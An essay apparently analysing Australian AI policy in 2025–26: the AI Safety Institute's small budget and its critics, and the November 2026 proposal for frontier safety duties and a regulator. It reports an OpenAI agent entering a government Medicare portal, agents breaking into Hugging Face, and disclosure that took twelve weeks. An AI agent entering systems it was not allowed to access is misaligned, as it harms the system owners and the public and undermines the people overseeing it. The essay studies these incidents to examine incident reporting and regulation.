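Industry and the public will mostly hear about the institute's findings through the National AI Centre, which the department chose as the main channel because it already had the contacts. This is efficient, but the centre's job is to promote the use of AI, which is why Greg Sadler wanted a separate safety body. The government said in the Plan that the institute would also publish its own safety research.

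The department chose Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, to lead the institute. According to ABC News, she had led the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI, including the introduction of an AI system on a patrol aircraft. She had also co-written a framework for governments using AI that became the national standard in 2024. Her experience is mainly in ethics, defence and government, whereas Michael Noetel had hoped for someone with a Silicon Valley background. Her experience may suit an institute that has to persuade other agencies, but it is less obviously useful for negotiating with OpenAI or Anthropic over access to their models.

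The institute opened somewhat late. Officials had planned to have their own testing of frontier models in place by 30 April. Charlton announced at a conference in Canberra that the institute was operational "as of today". Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* gives that date as 2 June.

By August the institute had started safety tests on frontier systems and finished a project with Gradient Institute on the risks of several AI agents working together, according to GovTech Review's *Government's AI safety priorities announced*. It was also working with the national research agency CSIRO on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. The campaign cared about these subjects, and a year earlier the government had no dedicated body to study them.

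### How small is the budget?

In its reply to the Senate committee, the Australian Government (2026) confirmed the official figure of A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, followed by A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. *National AI Plan* (Ayres and Charlton, 2025) gave A$29.9 million, and other sources differ by similarly small amounts.

The Australian figure covers four years and the British one is usually annual, so the table puts them on the same basis for comparison. The foreign figures, in Australian dollars, come from *AI on a budget*, Dudley-Nicholson's report for the news agency AAP, and from *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026). The last column divides the figures by approximate population.

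| Country | Published budget | Average per year | Per resident per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | A$29.8 million over four years | A$7.5 million | 27 cents |
| Britain | About A$120 million a year | A$120 million | A$1.70 |
| Canada | About A$50 million over five years | A$10 million | 24 cents |
| Singapore | About A$11 million a year | A$11 million | A$1.80 |

Britain spends about 16 times as much as Australia in total and about six times as much per resident. Canada spends a little more than Australia in total and slightly less per resident. Australia's budget therefore looks stingy compared with Britain's but not with Canada's, and critics preferred the comparison with Britain.

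Total spending is the better measure for testing models, because testing a dangerous model costs as much in a small country as in a large one. At a rough guess of A$200,000 a year per specialist, including overheads, the Australian budget would pay for fewer than 40 people, with nothing left for computing. An institute of that size can join tests led by other countries and check a few things that matter locally, but it cannot examine every major model as it comes out.

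### The critics and the minister

Chaney (2026) argued that the government should spend up to A$100 million a year on the institute. Her article, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, appeared in the policy journal Pearls and Irritations on 30 April. Her main example was Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that the British institute had tested early. She wrote that Australia had "had no such opportunity" and that it was unclear whether an underfunded institute could have contributed much anyway. She also thought expert advice would help the government avoid clumsy regulation, and that companies which test and certify AI would gather in countries with strong institutions.

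Her case is good on staff and computing but less convincing when she attributes Britain's early access to its funding, since Britain also started first and has a leading AI developer, Google DeepMind, in London. Australia could spend A$100 million a year and American companies might still have no particular reason to show it their models before release.

Pocock questioned Ayres about the budget at Senate Estimates a few weeks after Conroy's appointment. He compared it with the British and Canadian budgets, asked why the government had not publicly announced the appointment, and said it was "really out of step with most Australians". According to Dudley-Nicholson, Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment". He said the department was still recruiting and that the institute would "get stronger and better over time".

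Ayres also pointed out that the British and Canadian institutes sit inside government departments too, which is a fair answer to the complaint about independence. The more important difference is in hiring. Chaney's 2025 paper noted that Britain had offered high salaries to compete with technology companies, whereas the department planned to recruit in Canberra through ordinary public service procedures.

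The budget shows little sign of the growth he promised. The institute received A$3.5 million for 2025–26, when it barely existed, which leaves an average of about A$8.8 million for each of the next three years. After that, ongoing funding is A$7.9 million a year, before inflation. The government could add money later, but in mid-2026 it was planning for an institute that would stay about the same size or shrink slightly.

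Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, reported that speakers at an AI safety forum in July strongly supported a much larger budget. She called creating the institute a critical step and asked whether its funding matched the speed of AI development.

### Did the institute meet the promise or use it up?

Canberra created an institute but dropped the mandatory guardrails because almost any institute would satisfy the loose wording of the Seoul Declaration, and AI safety advocates had no other summit text that was as easy to use in their campaign.

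The critics changed their arguments accordingly. In her April article, Chaney made an economic case and did not mention Seoul. In the reported exchange at Estimates, Pocock relied on foreign budgets and Australian opinion.

In exchange, advocates gained some domestic promises that are easier to check. The government has said that the institute will test frontier models, regulators will report gaps in the law to it, and ministers will act if those gaps prove serious. If the institute finds a risk that no existing law covers, ministers will have to explain any failure to act on their own experts' advice. This gives advocates a stronger position than the Seoul summit did, but it depends on the institute finding such gaps and on someone making its advice public.

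Asked about the budget on the day of the announcement, Ayres also promised reporters that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly".

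## What moved the government to propose binding rules in 2026?

In December 2025 the Australian government chose to rely on existing law for AI, but eleven months later it decided that frontier AI companies needed binding rules and a regulator. Anthony Albanese announced the plan on 10 November 2026, and many news reports tied it to an OpenAI agent's entry into a Medicare data portal in June. The breach helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Albanese had promised a mandatory framework in July, before anyone in Canberra knew about the breach. By mid-September officials were already consulting on safety duties for frontier models. There is little sign that the summits influenced any of these steps.

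### A framework built around data centres

Albanese (2026) announced the Australian Standards for AI in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July. He spent most of the speech on investment, jobs, copyright and data centres. Large new data centres would have to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. The government had published expectations for data centres in March and now planned to make them mandatory.

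On copyright, Albanese said no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artists controlled the use and the price. This conflicted with the scheme Good Ancestors had sent to Andrew Charlton's office in May, which relied on owners opting out and ministers setting the payments.

He argued that Australia should act quickly, while it had bargaining power. AI companies need land and energy, which Australia has, so it could set terms before they built anything but would struggle to renegotiate afterwards. This argument is stronger for data centres, which companies cannot easily move, than for models that American companies train at home and sell to Australians over the internet.

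Albanese did not discuss testing, dangerous capabilities or loss of control, and he never used the word "safety". He mentioned frontier AI only to say that the government wanted the investment. He also said the goal was not to legislate "for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out altogether. The useful part for safety advocates was procedural, because the prime minister's own department now had an Office of AI and the government was aiming for a bill in early 2027, to which it could add safety duties.

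In a media release with the same title as the speech, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton did mention safety, after energy and water, among the requirements companies would have to meet. They also promised a separate set of consumer safety priorities, which six ministers published on 20 July, according to *Australian AI regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Lander & Rogers. In *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Rowland, Wells and colleagues promised a "digital duty of care" that would make AI companies design for safety, and further work on privacy, workplaces, consumer law and automated decisions by federal agencies. The duty of care might apply to the companies that build models, but most of the priorities concern everyday uses of AI. In a commentary two days later, Fraser (2026) welcomed the "renewed energy" but had reservations about the ministers' talk of priorities.

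### September: a consultation and a breach

By 18 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) had opened a consultation on the new standards. The consultation paper, *Getting it right* (PM&C 2026), is mainly about data centres, but a chapter on conditions for training AI in Australia begins with security and safety. In a newsletter, *AI companies would need to report 'rogue' incidents under proposed laws*, the reporter cmwlsn (2026) was "pleasantly surprised" to find safety arrangements for frontier models in the proposals. Experts had been asking for such arrangements for some time, but the government had barely mentioned them in its plans until then.

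The prime minister's office did not yet know about the Medicare breach when the paper came out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent enters the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service |
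| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
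| 23 September | Albanese discloses it in New York |

The table uses Australian time for the breach. White reports in *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* that Albanese gave the date as 18 June.

Someone at Services Australia could in theory have warned the people writing the consultation paper, but on 14 September the agency was still checking whether OpenAI's report was right. Officials at PM&C probably had other incidents in mind. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes several from recent months. In one, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

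OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records, so the direct harm seems to have been small. The delay did more political damage. OpenAI took about twelve weeks to tell the government, four of them after its own staff had documented the incident, and then wrote to an inbox for the general public. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that Albanese described the breach in a speech to the United Nations and told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

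The government was not very quick either, since its AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. The rapid review that followed therefore had to examine the government as well as OpenAI. PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, covered what AI companies must report, how departments share information, whether existing offences and penalties are adequate, and how to protect government networks. PM&C led the review, and the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the security agencies took part.

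### What Albanese proposed in November

The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It published the recommendations but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check how the reviewers arrived at their advice. Accepting the recommendations does not necessarily commit the government to new rules, since Recommendation 3 asks it only to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. The review also called for options on a "failure to prevent" offence, which would presumably make a company liable if it did not stop its systems from doing certain kinds of harm.

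Albanese went further than recommendation 3 on the same day by promising that reporting would be compulsory. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) counted six duties in the proposal. According to Xinhua and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, frontier AI companies would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of their models
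- assess the risks of their systems
- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
- notify the government rapidly of incidents
- keep disclosing their safety and security frameworks

A new regulator would enforce the duties and could impose significant penalties. The duties would be part of the AI Standards legislation, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*, so the government did eventually use the July framework for them.

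The proposal is much narrower than the mandatory guardrails of 2024, which would have covered organisations that use high-risk AI as well as those that build it. A bank or hospital that only uses a chatbot would apparently have no new duties. This makes it easier to win domestic support for the plan, since most of the cost would fall on a few foreign companies.

The new regulator would also be compatible with Charlton's case against a central AI authority. It would supervise AI developers, whom the National AI Plan had left largely alone, while existing regulators could still deal with AI in medicine or banking.

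The government defines frontier companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models, which is not precise enough for a law. It also has not decided who would do the evaluations, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties would be or how the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute. In July the government aimed to introduce a bill early in 2027, but EconoTimes reported in November that the government had set no date.

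The hardest problem may be deciding what the rules should cover. They would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, but OpenAI had not released the agent that entered the Medicare portal. A law that covered only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it. The proposed controls on development could cover such agents, but an Australian regulator would then have to inspect, or at least ask about, work inside an American laboratory. If OpenAI refused, the regulator's strongest threat would probably be to restrict the company's business in Australia, which would also hurt the Australians who use its products.

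### Looking for the summits

Albanese did not name a summit or mention the Network in his July speech. He, Ayres and Charlton also left both out of the accompanying release, though they mentioned the AI Safety Institute. The six ministers did mention the Network in the consumer safety priorities, where they said the institute was collaborating with it on best practice. PM&C cited no summit in the review's terms of reference, and Xinhua mentioned neither the summits nor the Network in its report of the November announcement.

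Prime ministers seldom cite old diplomatic statements in speeches, so this omission does not prove that the summits had no influence. But Ayres and Charlton cited Seoul in November 2025 to present the institute as a promise kept, and they would probably have cited it again if they had thought it would help. Albanese also had a reason to leave Seoul out, because a government that wants to be first gains little by saying it is carrying out what 27 countries agreed to two years earlier.

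The closest thing to an international commitment in the review documents is a reference to Australia's work on "a global approach to common standards for safety incident reporting". PM&C did not link this work to the summit series. The Network is one place this work could happen, but Albanese took the breach to the United Nations.

The content of the new duties is closer to the Seoul texts than the government's silence would suggest.

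| Proposed duty | Closest passage from Seoul | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Ministers recognised a role in promoting external tests of models developed at home | Foreign companies would have to allow tests too |
| Risk assessment | Ministers accepted a role in setting frameworks for managing risk | Companies would have a legal duty to assess risks |
| Security controls | Ministers would work with developers on safeguards | Controls would be compulsory |
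| Incident reporting | Leaders listed the monitoring of safety incidents as an optional step | Companies would have to report, and quickly |
| Disclosure of safety frameworks | Sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks | A voluntary promise would become law |
| Penalties | None, since the texts are soft commitments | A regulator could impose them |

The row on disclosure is the best evidence of a connection, because the companies' promise in Seoul was quite specific. But Australian officials could have taken any of these ideas from a foreign law or from the companies' own practice. By 2026 they were the obvious things to ask of a frontier developer. The summits may have helped make them obvious, which would be a real but very diffuse influence.

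The row on evaluation shows the biggest departure from the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which gave Australia almost nothing to test. Under the November plan, Australia would claim a say over any frontier company that operates there, wherever it builds its models. An advocate could not have derived this claim from the Seoul wording on evaluation, though the ministers accepted responsibility for how people deploy and use models, which points in the same direction.

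### Which cause explains which part

The disputes over data centres and copyright best explain the July framework. Both had organised groups behind them and needed a national decision, and Albanese gave them far more attention than any danger from AI itself. They explain why the government was drafting a law at all, but not why the law should cover incidents and model testing.

Attracting investment is a less obvious motive, because companies usually dislike regulation. The government wanted frontier companies to train their models in Australia, and Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reported that the country's cyber chief was pushing Anthropic and OpenAI on this. In the consultation paper, PM&C called it "an economic imperative" to get the rules for AI infrastructure right. According to EconoTimes, the government said in November that the safety duties would help attract investment.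 Companies may well accept some rules in exchange for quick approvals and legal certainty, but they could also build elsewhere.

Public distrust made binding rules popular, which can explain why announcing a regulator was politically safe. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) lists distrust among the government's concerns. But distrust can't explain why the government changed its mind within a year, because Australians were already distrustful in late 2025, when ministers dropped the guardrails.

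The remaining explanations are the breach and the advocates. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) describes the breach as strengthening a push already under way, and the dates support this. The breach probably made the biggest difference to the scope and strength of the rules. In September PM&C had placed safety among the conditions for companies training AI in Australia. In November Albanese extended the duties to every frontier company operating there and added a regulator. The consultation might have led to the same result without the breach, but a paper largely about electricity and water seems very unlikely to have done so within two months.

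The breach also countered the main objection to a frontier AI law, which was that existing rules were enough. A foreign company had run an agent that got into a government system, and had apparently been free to wait twelve weeks before disclosing it. The campaign group Good Ancestors had warned of such gaps in its "stress test" of Australian law, and the breach gave ministers independent evidence of them.

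Advocates inside and outside the campaign had spent years preparing for a moment like this. Information Age reported in 2025 that the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering was among the bodies calling for an institute. The July framework also partly resembles the flexible, aviation-style standards that Good Ancestors had suggested to Charlton's office. Albanese wanted the flexibility to deal with issues "in real time" and named civil aviation as a precedent. But aviation is a common comparison, so the similarity is weak evidence that Good Ancestors influenced the framework.

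The newsletter's remark about experts is better evidence, because it shows people outside government had been asking for frontier safety duties before officials proposed them. Someone at PM&C may have been responding to those requests, or to reports about Hugging Face. The drafts and internal emails behind the consultation paper would help settle the question, but they are not public.

### Who had already asked for a regulator

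The November proposal gave several of the government's critics, including the Greens and Kate Chaney, much of what they had demanded. After the breach, Pearlman reported that experts were calling for stronger AI regulation.

The opposition had been wary of economy-wide guardrails. But conservatives can more easily accept a law aimed at a few foreign developers than one that also covers Australian firms, especially after a breach of a government system. The government may not need the opposition's votes if the Greens support the bill.

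Unions have most at stake in AI safety at work, which the July priorities leave to a forum of government, employers and unions. A regulator for frontier developers would therefore not settle the unions' main questions, which are about jobs and surveillance. In his speech, Albanese appealed to unions by comparing the standards with the minimum wage and the eight-hour day.

AI safety advocates could fairly say the regulator is closer to their second request, an AI Act, than anything the government had offered before. But the government has only announced it, and had earlier gone back on Ed Husic's promise of guardrails.

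### From laggard to first mover

The campaign told ministers in 2025 that Australia had fallen behind its allies, but a year later ministers were telling the public that Australia led the world. Albanese, Ayres and Charlton wrote in July that their framework would be "the first to be legislated by a government worldwide". In his speech Albanese pointed to the ban on social media for children under 16, which he said more than 20 countries had copied or were copying.

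The July claim was about data centres and AI training, and may be true of the two combined. By November the government was using similar language about frontier safety. The Associated Press reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that the regulator would enforce "world-leading" legislated standards.

Australia would be following other jurisdictions on frontier safety. According to GovAI, several already require companies to report incidents. Those rules have large gaps. Californian officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. Australia could do better than both if it set a low reporting threshold and gave its regulator the power to investigate, but it has not yet promised either.

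The proposal would clearly put Australia ahead of Britain. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in Britain's protection. Among them, Britain has no statutory powers to get access to models, no independent verification of companies' safety claims, and no mandatory incident reporting. The Australian proposal covers all three, at least on paper. Britain's institute is well funded but still depends on companies agreeing to give it access.

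A campaigner in London could now cite Australia much as Greg Sadler once cited Britain. In Canberra that argument is now nearly useless, because a minister can answer any comparison with Britain by pointing to the regulator. Advocates can instead argue that a government that has called itself a leader will look foolish if the bill is delayed or weakened, and they can quote Albanese's own words rather than interpret a diplomatic text.

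The United States is the harder ally to satisfy. Most of the companies that the rules would bind are American, and one of their trade associations had already complained to Washington about Australia's earlier plans. Albanese said in July that the government would consult "our trading partners" on the framework, which suggests that it remembered the complaint. American policy was also changing. The Lowy Institute's *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, an article of 8 October, treated a White House pact on AI as a sign that institutions can change as fast as the technology. The article favoured readiness over leadership, which fits poorly with the government's boast.

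### A job checking other people's promises

Another Lowy Institute article, *AI needs trust*, published on 28 September, proposed a more specific international role for Australia, that of verifying that parties keep to agreed limits on AI. It compared these limits with nuclear disarmament and argued that they would fail without such checks.

This addresses a weakness of the summit texts. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul set up no body to check what anyone did afterwards, which is partly why the campaign could claim for months that only Australia had failed to deliver. A verifier could have settled that argument quickly and recorded that governments had missed their own deadline for proposing risk thresholds.

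Australia has some of what the job needs, including researchers with experience of the Network's joint tests. A law that made frontier companies accept independent evaluation would give Australian officials practice in getting access. The Lowy Institute's *The AI alarm is loud. The incident response is too quiet*, from October, made a related case for building the capacity to detect and report AI misbehaviour, on the grounds that slowing development is unrealistic.

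Australia would have obvious difficulty acting as a neutral party. Albanese called membership of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, an advantage in dealing with AI. Membership would help with American companies, but China would have little reason to let an American ally inspect its laboratories, and an agreement on frontier AI without China would leave out one of the two countries that matter most. Australia would also need far more staff than the AI Safety Institute can afford, and from 2027 the institute may also have to help a domestic regulator.
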